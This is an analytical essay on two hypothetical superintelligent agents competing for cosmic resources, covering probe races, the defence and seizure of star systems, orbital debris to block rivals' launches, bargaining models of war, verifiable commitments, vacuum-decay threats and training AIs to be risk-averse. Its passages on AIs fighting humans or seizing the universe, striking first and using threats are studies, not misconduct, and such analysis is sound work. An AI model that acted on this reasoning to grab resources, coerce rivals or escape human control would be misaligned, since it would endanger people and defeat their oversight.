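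The top speed may not be a sharp limit. *Space races* notes that an agent could in principle use any amount of matter for heavier shields against dust, though radiation and drag from the faint microwaves that fill space would eventually stop this. At the most extreme speed the paper considers, a probe has 100 million times the kinetic energy of one of the same mass at 0.87*c*, but the agent would only have to gather fuel from a region 464 times as wide. Greenblatt therefore seems to be right about speed. Spending matters a great deal up to the limit, but reaching it takes a very small part of what the agents stand to win.

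### Spending on numbers

If A and B both launch at the top speed, either can still raise its chance of arriving first by sending more probes, like buying more lottery tickets. *Space races* treats this as an exception to its general finding that settlement wastes little. The comparison with a lottery is exact if every probe's travel time varies at random in the same way. Each probe then has the same chance of arriving first, so A's chance of winning a target equals its share of the probes sent there. This gives *r* = 1, as in Wei Dai's model.

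The lottery breaks down if there is a minimum travel time and one agent has even a small head start. Suppose each agent's probes arrive at random times over a day, but A's day begins ten minutes before B's. With ten probes each, B has about a 47 percent chance of arriving first. With a thousand each, at least one of A's probes almost always lands in the first ten minutes, before any of B's can, and B's chance falls to about 0.05 percent. If B then sends a million probes against A's thousand, its chance rises only to about 0.09 percent. B has spent a thousand times as much as A and gained almost nothing, so it would do better not to try.

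So *r* depends on how much travel times vary compared with the head start. Over a billion light-years, a difference in speed of one part in a trillion changes the arrival time by about nine hours. Real probes might vary by much more, which would outweigh a ten-minute head start and leave the contest a lottery. B could also send some probes at speeds that would destroy most of them, hoping that one would arrive before A's.

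Extra probes also insure against accidents, but this benefit shrinks quickly as more are sent. If one in 31 survives the trip, 40 probes have about a 73 percent chance of delivering at least one. With 400, the chance is above 99.999 percent, so further probes add almost no protection.

The return on spending also depends on how much the first probe to arrive can hold. If it could hold an entire galaxy, sending more probes would raise an agent's chance of winning the whole galaxy. If it could hold only the star where it landed, an agent with ten times as many probes could claim ten times as many stars at first, and *r* would again be close to 1 until every useful star had an owner. Wei Dai's escorts could raise *r* above 1, since a slightly larger fleet might destroy a smaller one while losing few of its own ships.

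### How much the agents would have available to burn

A and B can't spend territory they haven't captured, so the loss can be small even when *r* is high. If the prize in Wei Dai's model were a hundred galaxies instead of one, each agent would want to spend 25 galaxies but would own only half a galaxy. Both would spend everything they had, and the total loss would be one galaxy out of 101.

In the real contest, A and B would start with even less relative to what they are competing for. They have one solar system between them, and the reachable universe holds about 20 billion galaxies. If probes can fly directly from here to all of them at top speed, colonies along the way can't reach any unclaimed galaxy sooner. The race to arrive first could then use up at most one star out of roughly 2 × 10²¹, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy. Greenblatt would be right about the total even if *r* were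 2.

This changes completely if ships have a limited range. Galaxies in the reachable universe are on average about 10 million light-years apart, so Wei Dai's example of a range ten times that distance is about 100 million light-years. Settlers would need around 165 steps to reach the edge, filling space in layers, with each layer launching the ships that compete for the next. After the first few steps, each layer is only slightly larger than the one before it, so Wei Dai's model of burning one galaxy to win another fits fairly well. If *r* is 1 at every step, A and B burn about half of every layer except the last, or nearly half the reachable universe in total. If *r* is 0.1, they burn about 5 percent.

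They could burn that much only if they could use up galaxies quickly. The frontier takes about 100 million years to cross one layer, so settlers who relied on starlight could use at most about 1 percent of the light a star emits in its lifetime, whatever the value of *r*. They would probably use much less, because settlers who waited to collect that much would launch too late.

But the light a star emits over its lifetime carries only about 1/1,500 of the energy in its mass. Wei Dai suggested that settlers might release the rest with small black holes, which turn matter into radiation as they evaporate. By the standard formula, a black hole of 300,000 tonnes would radiate away its mass in less than a century. It would be far smaller than a proton, and nobody knows how to make or feed one.

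A loss as large as Wei Dai fears therefore requires a short range, fast conversion of matter into energy and a value of *r* near 1. Greenblatt's conclusion holds if any one of these conditions fails, so it is the likelier of the two on present knowledge. A participant in the discussion who had studied the question the year before had come to a similar view. This person once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a galaxy, but now put the chance at about 30 percent, partly because Hanson never estimates what fraction settlers would lose. The participant also agreed with Armstrong and Sandberg that settling a galaxy takes few hops, but was less sure about travel between galaxies.

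None of these conditions has had much study. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of *r* for a race between probes, or a model that calculates the fraction lost over many steps of such a race, given limited range and realistic harvesting times. The range is also uncertain because it depends on how much dust lies between galaxies and how well a machine can last for 100 million years. Variation in travel times, which depends mostly on launch accuracy, dust and gas, might be the easiest to study first. Comparing it with the size of the head start would show whether each extra probe adds a chance of arriving first.

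## Whether settled systems can be defended

Arriving first at a star matters only if A can keep it. If defending a settled system takes few resources, the order of arrival determines each agent's share, and A and B can stop putting resources into the contest once every system has an owner. Shulman's patient settlers could then safely turn to their real goals. If attackers usually win, a better weapon invented late could undo centuries of expansion, and every owner would have to keep arming for as long as it had a rival.

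Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, lists a strong advantage for defenders as one of three conditions that could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the example of farming, which spread because farmers could support more people and take land from hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were worse fed and more often ill. A world government could prevent such an outcome by banning whatever gives competitors an edge, and strong coordination between many parties could do the same. A strong defensive advantage works without any agreement, because local authorities can ignore their competitors and still survive. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life while farmers had no ships that could reach them. Similarly, if A could reliably defend its star,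 it could use the whole star to compute digits of pi, however heavily B armed.

Assadi thinks an evolutionary future would be hard to avoid if all three conditions failed. Someone who gives each a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, should therefore put the chance of such a future at at least 12.5 percent. Assadi doesn't claim to know whether technology will ultimately favour defence.

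### Destroying a system from far away

A could try to destroy B's system or take it over. Destroying it is easier in one important way, because a weapon doesn't have to slow down. At 0.99*c*, one kilogram of anything carries about as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT.

B would also get little warning. If it saw the launch, it would have 16 days before a weapon travelling at 0.99*c* arrived from the nearest star, because the weapon would be only slightly slower than the light from its launch. If B missed the launch and noticed the weapon only when it passed a sensor one light-day out, it would have about 15 minutes at 0.99*c* and a minute and a half at 0.999*c*. A laser beam would arrive with no warning.

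Distance also helps B because A has to aim using old information. From 4.25 light-years away, A sees B's collectors where they were 4.25 years ago, and its beam takes just as long to get there. If a collector changed its speed by one millimetre per second at the start of those 8.5 years, it would end up nearly 270 kilometres from where A expected it. Planets can't dodge like this, and neither can a complete Dyson swarm, because it has to surround its star.

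Such a swarm might be fragile. Armstrong and Sandberg's design turns half of Mercury into thin collectors, and vaporising metal takes roughly ten million joules per kilogram. If A could turn a third of its own star's output into a well-aimed beam, it would deliver enough energy to vaporise the whole swarm in under four hours. A would have to concentrate the beam on a small part of the swarm at a time, because spreading it over the whole face would add only about a third to the energy the collectors already absorb from sunlight. Nobody knows how to build such a beam, and B could protect itself with mirrors or clouds of dust, so the calculation shows only that a star emits enough energy within hours to vaporise a swarm.

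However, B could rebuild. If a thousandth of the swarm survived and B could find enough material, the swarm would be back to full size in about seven years at the doubling time worked out earlier. If A were 100 light-years away, it wouldn't see whether its strike had worked until 100 years after the strike landed. A would have to keep firing blindly, using energy that it wanted for computing, or send machines to occupy the system.

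Stone also thinks established systems favour the defender, for similar reasons. He expects repairs to take fewer resources than interstellar attacks, and suggests surrounding each system with a field of debris to absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest. He guesses that a defender needs only a fifth of its swarm's output, and perhaps only a twentieth, to hold off an attacker using the full output of an equal swarm. If the figure is a fifth, five such attackers acting together would take up the defender's entire output. Stone also concedes that a laser or particle beam could destroy a system whose defences were down, so owners might have to keep constant watch even if nobody ever attacked.

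### Taking a system and holding it

To use B's system, A has to stop its machines there. Even with a perfect rocket, braking from 0.99*c* takes so much fuel that landing a kilogram of machinery requires about 14 times as much launch energy as hitting the system with a kilogram at that speed.

Braking also reveals the attacker, because the exhaust has to point towards the destination. A probe that brakes at a hundred times Earth's gravity needs about 25 days to stop from 0.99*c*, and the light from its engine reaches B about three days before the probe does. When the probe arrives, it is moving slowly and has no more energy than it brought, while B can use the output of a whole star against it.

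All this assumes that the defender has had time to build something. Stone thinks a new settlement would be easy to attack until it had a primitive swarm, which he guesses might take about twenty years. If he is right, arriving first isn't enough to hold a system. Suppose A's probes travel at 0.999*c* and B's at 0.99*c*, and both leave together. A arrives at least twenty years ahead only at systems more than about 2,200 light-years away. At closer systems, B arrives while A is still easy to attack. If both travel at the same speed and A leaves a month earlier, A has only a month to prepare, however far away the system is.

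So even if mature systems are nearly impossible to capture, an agent that reaches a system might not keep it. The first fight at each star could be between two small seeds and whatever they had managed to build. An agent that expected this might send several seeds to each target, or seeds that could fight, and so use some of the resources that easy defence was supposed to save.

### Torres's argument for war and the reply to it

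The case for expecting war in space also rests on mistrust. Torres, a writer on existential risk, argued in the magazine Nautilus in 2018 that settlers on different worlds would diverge into new species with their own cultures and ideologies, and would find it hard to understand or trust one another. Each would then face what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One side builds defences, the other mistakes them for preparations to attack and arms in response, and the two can end up at war although both wanted peace.

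Torres thinks a government could not protect star systems from each other, as it can protect people on Earth, because help would come far too late. A message to the planet Gliese 581 d takes more than 20 years to arrive, and a ship at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80. Deterrence would fail too, because with billions of species about, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. Defences have also often lagged behind new weapons. A species that merely feared an attack would have a reason to strike first.

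A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, rejects most of this. It traces aggression to natural selection and expects civilisations that are no longer biological to be more peaceful. But A and B could still fight over metal without feeling any hostility. The reply accepts that incompatible goals can also cause conflict, but says Torres must show that such goals would lead to war.

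Its military argument is more relevant. Unless one side had far better technology, defenders would be orders of magnitude better at reconnaissance, supply and concentrating their forces. They could also destroy everything in the system except the star, leaving an invader nothing to plunder. And an invader would have no need to plunder while billions of stars were undefended. A weapon that could destroy a galaxy, which Torres had raised as a possibility, would need the energy equivalent of more than 3,000 Suns' entire mass just to pull the Milky Way's stars apart.

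But the reply also admits that nobody has made a serious strategic study of interstellar war, and it gives no calculation to support the claim about orders of magnitude. The point about undefended stars holds only while some are left. A and B would be trying to claim every star within reach, so defence would matter most once there were no unclaimed stars. Destroying a system's planets would make an invasion less rewarding, but the invader would still get the star. It would need other material to start collecting the star's mass.

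Torres's argument also needs changes before it fits A and B. Their goals conflict from the start, so they don't need to diverge. With only two parties, B would know who had attacked it. Deterrence would depend on whether B could still hit back after a first strike, which would be easier if its settlements were widely scattered. If the settlements' goals drifted over time, A and B would no longer be the only parties, and attackers would again be hard to identify.

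According to the reply, an agent that values spaceships would quickly defeat one that, like B, values paperclips, if the two started from equal positions. This seems wrong if B can put off making paperclips until it is safe, as Shulman's Eudaimonians put off their own goal.

### Shutting a rival out within one solar system

Light crosses the inner solar system in minutes, so distance gives A and B little protection while they share a star. One of them might be able to cut the other off from energy or space without a war.

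Stone suggests that shading a rival's collectors could start a race towards the Sun, ending only when collectors became too hot to work or needed too many resources to cool. He sees this as a reason to doubt that several owners could share the Sun's output stably, and thinks the agent with the best design might win.

Rough arithmetic suggests that shading could undo a large head start. A full swarm at a quarter of Mercury's distance from the Sun has a sixteenth of the area of one at Mercury's distance, so it needs about a sixteenth of the material. B could therefore be four doublings behind A, or nearly three years, and still intercept all of A's sunlight. Heat would make this difficult. If the collectors turn a third of the light into power and radiate the rest from both sides, they reach about 210°C at Mercury's distance and 690°C at a quarter of it, which is hot enough to melt aluminium.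 Better materials would therefore be a large advantage, which favours the agent that has done more research. A could still use some of the waste heat from B's swarm, and could also shoot at the new collectors while B was putting them in place.

An agent might instead try to keep its rival on Earth. Moorhouse examined one way to do this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. The idea is to fill low orbits with small grains that would wreck any rocket passing through. If *n* is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume, *σ* is the area the rocket presents to them, *v* is their relative speed and *T* is the time the rocket spends among them, it survives with probability

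exp(−*nσvT*).

The exponent is the expected number of fatal hits per launch, currently about one in two million. If it rose to 10, a rival would need around 15,000 launches for one to be likely to get through.

Forethought says 6,000 tons of grains a millimetre wide would be enough, which SpaceX's Starship rocket could lift in about forty flights. That seems to be a unit conversion error, because the note's own formula gives about 60,000 tons. Launching that much would take some 400 flights and cost $60 billion at the note's price of $1,000 per kilogram, which a large state could still afford. These figures are for the worst case, in which every grain is fatal, and Moorhouse expects the real amount to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger.

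Shielding would help the rival a lot. At such speeds, even thin foil breaks up a grain and spreads its energy, so a second layer can absorb it. The International Space Station relies on shields of this kind. A smaller craft would also help. Moorhouse assumes a rocket that presents 100 square metres. If B could launch its seeds in a craft that presented only one square metre, the expected number of hits would fall from 10 to 0.1, and nine in ten such craft would get through, though B might need only one.

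A would first send self-sufficient machines beyond Earth and then block the way behind them with debris. Moorhouse doubts the plan would work. He points out that others could respond by sabotaging A's launch sites, hurrying their own craft into space or forming a coalition against it. If A could defeat all of them on Earth, it would hardly need the debris. Launching moon rock instead would take much less energy per kilogram, but he estimates that the material would need three to six months to settle into low orbit and that most of it would be lost on the way.

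A superintelligent agent would probably look for a more effective way to block access to space than sand. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* acknowledges that much more effective methods may exist, and compares the problem to shooting down missiles while their engines are still burning. An agent that could reliably shoot down every launch would control access to space for as long as its weapons lasted, and would keep its rivals from competing for the Sun.

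### Where separate expansions meet

Two civilisations that begin in distant galaxies would meet under different conditions. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use a model much like Olson's, in which all civilisations spread at the same speed and stop when they meet. They estimate that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The earliest civilisations tend to gain the most territory.

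Those final sizes depend on every civilisation keeping what it holds at the moment of contact. Hanson and colleagues assume this only to have something concrete to calculate, and leave open whether neighbours would fight or keep peaceful borders. Their estimates of when civilisations meet don't depend on this assumption. The model can therefore be used to estimate where borders would first form, but it isn't evidence that they would stay there.

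The size of a territory might matter little at first. At the assumed density of galaxies, a territory of ten million galaxies is about a billion light-years in radius. Help from the centre would take at least a billion years to reach the border, so the early fighting would be between outposts in neighbouring galaxies. Neither side would have the defender's usual advantage of distance, because both would be about equally far from any outpost under attack. If both sides had raced outward as Hanson described in 1998, their outposts would also have few resources left, having used nearly everything on seeds. The side that had left more settlers behind the frontier could then bring up reinforcements sooner.

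A and B are unlikely to meet like this, since they start in the same solar system. But whichever of them won, or both if they shared the territory, might eventually face a third party. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that a civilisation has to deal with competition again each time it meets one from another planet, so a singleton at home would not be enough.

Cosmic expansion would eventually protect surviving agents from attack by other groups of galaxies. Assadi mentions that it will cut these groups off from each other in tens of billions of years. By the earlier figures for the reachable universe, groups 100 million light-years apart would lose contact after about 90 billion years, and groups 10 million light-years apart after about 130 billion. Expansion would never separate galaxies held together by gravity, so the agents in them would still have to rely on their own defences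 against each other.

### What would settle the balance

The most useful number would be the ratio of the resources a defender must use to those an attacker uses. Stone guesses that it is between 0.05 and 0.2 for established systems, but he derives this from general considerations. A proper estimate would require calculating how much of a particular system, such as a complete swarm around a star like the Sun, an attacker could destroy with a given amount of energy. The calculation would have to include how well a beam stays focused, how far away a defender can detect an object moving near the speed of light, and how fast the defender can move, shield or replace its collectors. The ratio probably depends on distance and the number of attackers.

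Seizing a system needs a separate estimate, because the attacker has to stop and then survive long enough to build. The main unknown is how quickly a new settlement becomes too strong for the next arrival to dislodge. If that takes days, whoever arrives first will almost always keep the system, but if it takes decades, most of the systems near A and B's home could change hands after the first probe lands.

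The rough figures above suggest that a swarm would take few resources to wreck but many to capture. If so, A and B could each destroy what the other owned but not take it, and each would hold its territory only as long as the other saw no gain in destroying it.

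## Whether rival agents could agree not to waste resources

If A and B can wreck each other's territory, or burn much of it in a race, both have a reason to negotiate. In Wei Dai's contest for a second galaxy, each agent finished with 0.75 of a galaxy, although splitting it without a contest would have left each with 1. Carlsmith calls coordination the classic solution and mentions a common hope that better technology will make agents much better at it. On the optimistic view, two superintelligent agents would foresee the waste and agree on a division first.

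### How much room there is for a deal

The political scientist James Fearon used similar reasoning in 1995 to ask why wars happen at all. War destroys some of what the two sides want, so some division of it should leave both better off than fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and AIs, and much of that analysis also applies to A and B.

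Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources. Fighting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B, so both prefer a deal that gives A a share between

*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

With even odds and a war that destroys a fifth of the resources, any share from 40 to 60 percent is acceptable to both sides. (Goldstein prints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which would put both limits at 40 percent in this case.) The distance between the limits always equals *d*, so the more destructive a war would be, the more deals are possible.

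However, A and B may disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance of winning at *a* and B puts A's chance at *b*, no division satisfies both when

*a* − *b* > *d*/(1 − *d*).

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a deal becomes impossible only when the rival agents disagree about either side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy only 1 percent, a disagreement of just over one point is enough. So disagreement is most likely to prevent a deal where fighting would waste the least.

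Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree a lot about their odds of victory, because they have never fought before, tests of AI ability don't translate into those odds, and the two might analyse the same evidence differently. A and B would probably reason more alike than a person and an AI do. But they would have no past wars to learn from either, and each could gain by bluffing. A might also be unable to prove its strength without losing it, for example if its advantage is a flaw in B's software that B could repair once A revealed it. They might avoid this by jointly building a program that examined both sides' secrets, reported only the odds and then erased itself.

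### Promises that the other side can check

Each side also needs assurance that the other will keep the deal. People mostly rely on courts and reputations for this, but software agents might be able to read each other's code.

Suppose A and B each let a program decide how much to spend in Wei Dai's contest, and each program can read the other. Both could submit the same program, which spends nothing and splits the galaxy evenly if the other program is identical to it, and spends 0.25 otherwise. If both do this, each gets 1. If A submits anything else, B's program spends 0.25 and A gets at most 0.75, so A has no reason to change. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

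Requiring identical programs is a crude test. A more flexible test has to predict what different code will do. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible program, but A and B could choose programs simple enough to check. B would find it harder to confirm that A's program controls all of A's launchers and that A hasn't hidden others.

Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats the credibility of commitments as a central question about conflict between AI systems. More credible commitments would not always help, because an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat.

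A and B could go further and merge. A commenter in the discussion *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* suggests that rival AIs would prefer to pool their resources in a single AI with a combined goal, though each would most like to cheat the other. The commenter guesses that they would use a fraction of a percent of their resources to check for cheating and the rest to pursue an average of their goals.

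A weighted average of A's and B's utilities might be a poor choice for them. Suppose every tonne of matter is worth one unit to A as computers or one unit to B as paperclips. If the merged agent maximizes 0.51 times A's utility plus 0.49 times B's, it turns everything into computers, because each tonne scores slightly higher that way. With equal weights, every division scores the same. If the agent instead maximizes the product of the two utilities, it gives each goal half the matter, because *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the fraction turned into computers, is largest when *x* is one half.

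A less drastic agreement would divide space before anyone launches. For example, A could take every galaxy on one side of a plane through the Sun and B every galaxy on the other. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that rivals tend to settle on conspicuous boundaries, such as a shoreline, which each expects the other to respect. He worries that people and AIs are too different to find such boundaries. A and B are more alike than people and AIs are, but if A had 60 percent of the power, they might disagree about whether the obvious division was 50–50 or 60–40.

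Rival agents could probably police an agreement not to waste resources while both were still in their home solar system. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes would take about as much energy as humanity uses in a year and a half, which would be hard to hide from a rival a few light-minutes away. A seed leaving at 100 kilometres per second would be much easier to hide but would take nearly 13,000 years to reach the nearest star.

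Whether monitoring is worthwhile depends on how much the race would waste. If the launches used only two billionths of the Sun's lifetime output, as in the earlier estimate for fast, heavy probes, devoting half a percent of all resources to monitoring would waste far more than the race. Monitoring is worthwhile only if it prevents a war or a much more wasteful kind of race.

### When one side expects to grow stronger

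Even if A and B know each other's strength exactly, they may fail to agree because their strength is about to change. Goldstein explains this with two rounds of bargaining, in which the winner of a war in the first round also gets the second round's prize.

Suppose the prize today, the solar system, is worth 1, and a later prize is worth 100. The odds are even now, but A is improving itself faster and will have a 90 percent chance of winning by the second round. War at any time destroys a fifth of what is at stake. If B attacks now, it expects

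0.5 × 0.8 × 101 = 40.4.

If B waits, A will later accept nothing less than the value of fighting, 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. B will then get at most 28, or 29 if A also hands over the whole solar system today. So B attacks. A would promise B 45 to avoid this, because that would leave A with 56 instead of the 40.4 it expects from war. But B has no reason to believe that A will keep the promise once A is stronger. A could also foresee the attack and strike first.

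Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state acting before its rival gained strength. He also cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often reach agreements when power shifts gradually, so sudden shifts are more dangerous. In the earlier growth example with *p* = 2, A went from twice B's capability to eleven times in about 33 days, which could leave B very little time to negotiate.

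Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities, but the cap may itself be impossible to negotiate. If B lets A improve a little, A becomes a little stronger and can demand more next time. Some territory creates the same problem. Goldstein mentions the Golan Heights, where he says whoever held the high ground would have had a decisive advantage. Mercury might be the equivalent for A and B, if whoever got its metal could build the first swarm. Binding programs would solve the problem if B could verify in advance that A would be unable to rewrite its program after becoming stronger.

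### Promises across light-years

Once A and B have colonies, neither can watch the other closely. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes two people in different galaxies who each agree to run computations that the other values. From a distance, the promised computation may look the same as any other. Even if one of them detects cheating, it happened about two million years earlier. Forethought concludes that any system of observing and punishing offences over millions of light-years is bound to fail.

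That seems too strong for an exchange that lasts long enough. Suppose A makes paperclips for B in the Milky Way, and in return B calculates digits for A in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. B values the paperclips at twice the resources it spends on the digits. If B stops calculating, A keeps making paperclips for 2.5 million years, until it finds out. A patient B gains from this only if the exchange had less than five million years left to run, and stars last much longer than that. The example assumes that A can detect the cheating and that B has nothing to take and keep by force. If B seized a galaxy instead, the gain might be permanent, and the threat to stop making paperclips might not deter it.

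Forethought also cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months. Light travels a quarter of a light-year in that time, and the nearest star is 17 times as far away.

Building on an idea from the AI Futures Project's supplement on space governance, Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else in the new colony. It would stop further probes from leaving if they lacked a copy of it or broke rules against wasteful racing. It could also enforce contracts between star systems, but would otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves.

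For A and B, this would mean creating a third agent stronger than either of them. They would have to finish designing it before the first capable probe left, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up with the probe. Forethought also points out that bad rules might become permanent, and that the nightwatchman would need to watch every large industrial site.

A flaw in the nightwatchman could also affect every colony at once. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If all colonies use the same design, there is a 1 percent chance that they all fail. If they are split equally among ten independent designs, there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one design fails, but each failure affects only a tenth of the colonies. Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow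 code.

### Whether a central authority would allow expansion at all

Hanson expects a central authority to be tempted by a simpler rule, a ban on settlement beyond some manageable distance. In the Overcoming Bias post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he thinks a strong world government is likely within the coming centuries. It would regulate competition, population growth and changes in values, and independent colonies could undo that regulation. Giving colonies a role in governing would slow every decision, but without one they might escape control.

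One lasting failure could defeat such a ban, because a single group that escaped could fill the space everyone else had left empty. The risk would grow as colonies multiplied and technology improved. A commenter on Hanson's essay asked why a governor sent to a distant colony would keep obeying orders when replacements would take generations to arrive.

A ban could also waste far more than the race it prevented. In the worst race considered earlier, settlers burned about half of the reachable universe. If A and B agreed to stay in the Milky Way, they would leave about 20 billion other galaxies unused. An authority that let them expand under rules would avoid this loss. It would also be less fragile than a ban, because a colony that broke free would find little left to take if settlers already held most systems and could defend them.

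But A and B would still have to decide who controlled the authority. If A could secretly influence its design, A would win everything without a war. So B should refuse to join unless it can check the design at least as well as A can, even if the alternative is a race that wastes resources.

### When the more cautious side loses

An agreement can prevent all waste and still be bad for one of the parties. This matters for the claim in Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* that a similarly sized group of people could match an unaligned AI's influence by copying its strategy.

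The claim is easiest to defend in a constant-sum game. If A and B have equal positions and their payoffs always add up to 1, A can copy B's strategy, and each can then expect half. If they can destroy part of the total, copying guarantees A only as much as B gets, which may be nothing. A may also have more to lose from a strategy than B does, in which case being able to copy it won't help.

Wei Dai illustrates this with a small game that at most one player can win. The table gives the value of each outcome.

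| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the win. If A passes, B gets the same three choices, with a 60 percent chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

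To solve the game, start with B's move. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B would press. A can predict this and compares its own choices:

- pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8,
- passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because B will press,
- surrendering is worth 2.

A surrenders. Nobody presses a button or destroys anything, and no other result would be better for both players. But if neither had a button, each would have an even chance of winning at the end, which would be worth 2.5 to A and 1.5 to B. With the buttons, A gets 2 and B gets 3. The buttons work equally well, but A is less willing to risk a disaster because it sees some value in B's victory.

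Our A, which wants only digits of pi, would put no value on B's victory. It would gain nothing by surrendering, so it would press, with a 40 percent chance that both lose. In this game, A surrenders only if it values B's victory at more than 1.8, which requires some sympathy for B's goal. If the agents could divide the prize, B could keep A from pressing by offering A two-thirds of it, which is worth 2 to A and leaves B with 1 instead of nothing.

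Greenblatt allows a few exceptions to his view that the contest is close to constant-sum once people have solved alignment. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light destroys all the particles in its path. He also thinks agents could fairly easily negotiate an end to wasteful racing, since few are likely to want to burn resources for the sake of it. Wei Dai replies that easy negotiation doesn't make the game constant-sum, because the agents in his example also reach an efficient result. Greenblatt may well be right that little would go to waste, but that doesn't establish that the more cautious side would get a fair share.

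Vacuum decay could give a small party a lot of bargaining power. Suppose A holds 99 percent of all resources, B holds 1 percent, and B threatens to destroy everything by triggering vacuum decay. If A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B will carry out the threat, A would give up to 9.9 percent of the total to prevent it. B could end up with nearly eleven times what it had. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that anyone could trigger vacuum decay deliberately, even at technological maturity.

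A could try to remove B's incentive to threaten it by binding itself never to give in. This works if B learns of the commitment before making its own, but if B has already bound itself to carry out the threat, both lose everything. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, perhaps before it understands the situation well. Clifton's agenda also discusses surrogate goals as a way to make threats less harmful. A could come to dislike the production of some worthless object as much as the loss of its computers. If B then threatened to produce the object instead of attacking the computers, carrying out the threat would destroy nothing A originally cared about.

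### Whether extra resources are worth less or more

Agents that gain little from extra resources have less reason to fight for all of them. Suppose a fight would destroy nothing and give A an even chance of winning or losing everything. For three ways of valuing a share *x*, the table shows the certain share that would be as good for A as fighting, and the divisions that two such agents could both accept.

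| Value of a share *x* | Certain share A would accept | Shares for A that suit both |
|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 25% | 25% to 75% |
| *x* | 50% | exactly 50% |
| *x*² | 71% | none |

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) uses the same reasoning to propose training AIs so that extra resources matter less and less to them. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe. One with strongly diminishing returns would cooperate for a promise of $394, even if it thought people were only 51 percent likely to pay. The approach fails if the AI is almost certain to win. By the same logic, if A had an overwhelming lead, it would have little reason to bargain with B, whatever its attitude to risk.

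Wei Dai's black-hole example corresponds to the last row, because capacity for entropy grows with the square of mass. If two agents each keep half the matter, each has a quarter of the full capacity. A fight that destroyed nothing would give each an even chance of the full capacity, which is worth more, so each would prefer fighting to living peacefully apart. But if they pool their matter, each can use half of the full capacity without a fight.

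The agents could also divide the pooled capacity fairly and simply. If A brings 90 percent of the matter and B brings 10 percent, their separate capacities would be 0.81 and 0.01, but their combined capacity would be 1. If they split the gain of 0.18 equally, A gets 0.90 and B gets 0.10, in proportion to the matter they brought. The same is true for any other starting shares. Both agents would still have to trust whoever controlled the black hole.

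Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that diminishing returns are common and favour cooperation. He gives the example of hunter-gatherers whose luck varies. Extra food is worth little to someone who already has plenty, but sharing it can keep alive a neighbour who will return the favour later. He thinks advanced AIs would face similar pressure to cooperate as they evolve, and would gain so little from more resources that they might have no reason to settle whole galaxies.

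Much of his evidence is about people, and it is mixed. Studies have found that life satisfaction rises only with the logarithm of income. But in some experiments, people gave away a smaller share as the sum grew, or became more willing to lie as the stakes rose.

An agent with logarithmic returns to resources would be very willing to compromise. Instead of an even chance of owning 100 billion stars or just one, it would accept as few as about 316,000 for certain. But each doubling of its territory would add the same value. There are about 36 doublings between one star and a galaxy of 100 billion, and another 34 between that galaxy and the reachable universe. If launching probes to the galaxies within reach takes only six hours of the Sun's energy output, even this agent would have good reason to expand.

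A and B would be harder to satisfy, because another tonne of metal gives B as many paperclips as the last one did, and A's demand for computers has no clear limit either. An agent with diminishing returns might also do badly in negotiations with either of them. If A instead valued a share *x* of the resources at √*x*, while B valued every unit equally, A would accept 25 percent rather than fight at even odds, but B would insist on at least half. They could easily avoid a war by agreeing to give A between a quarter and a half of the resources.
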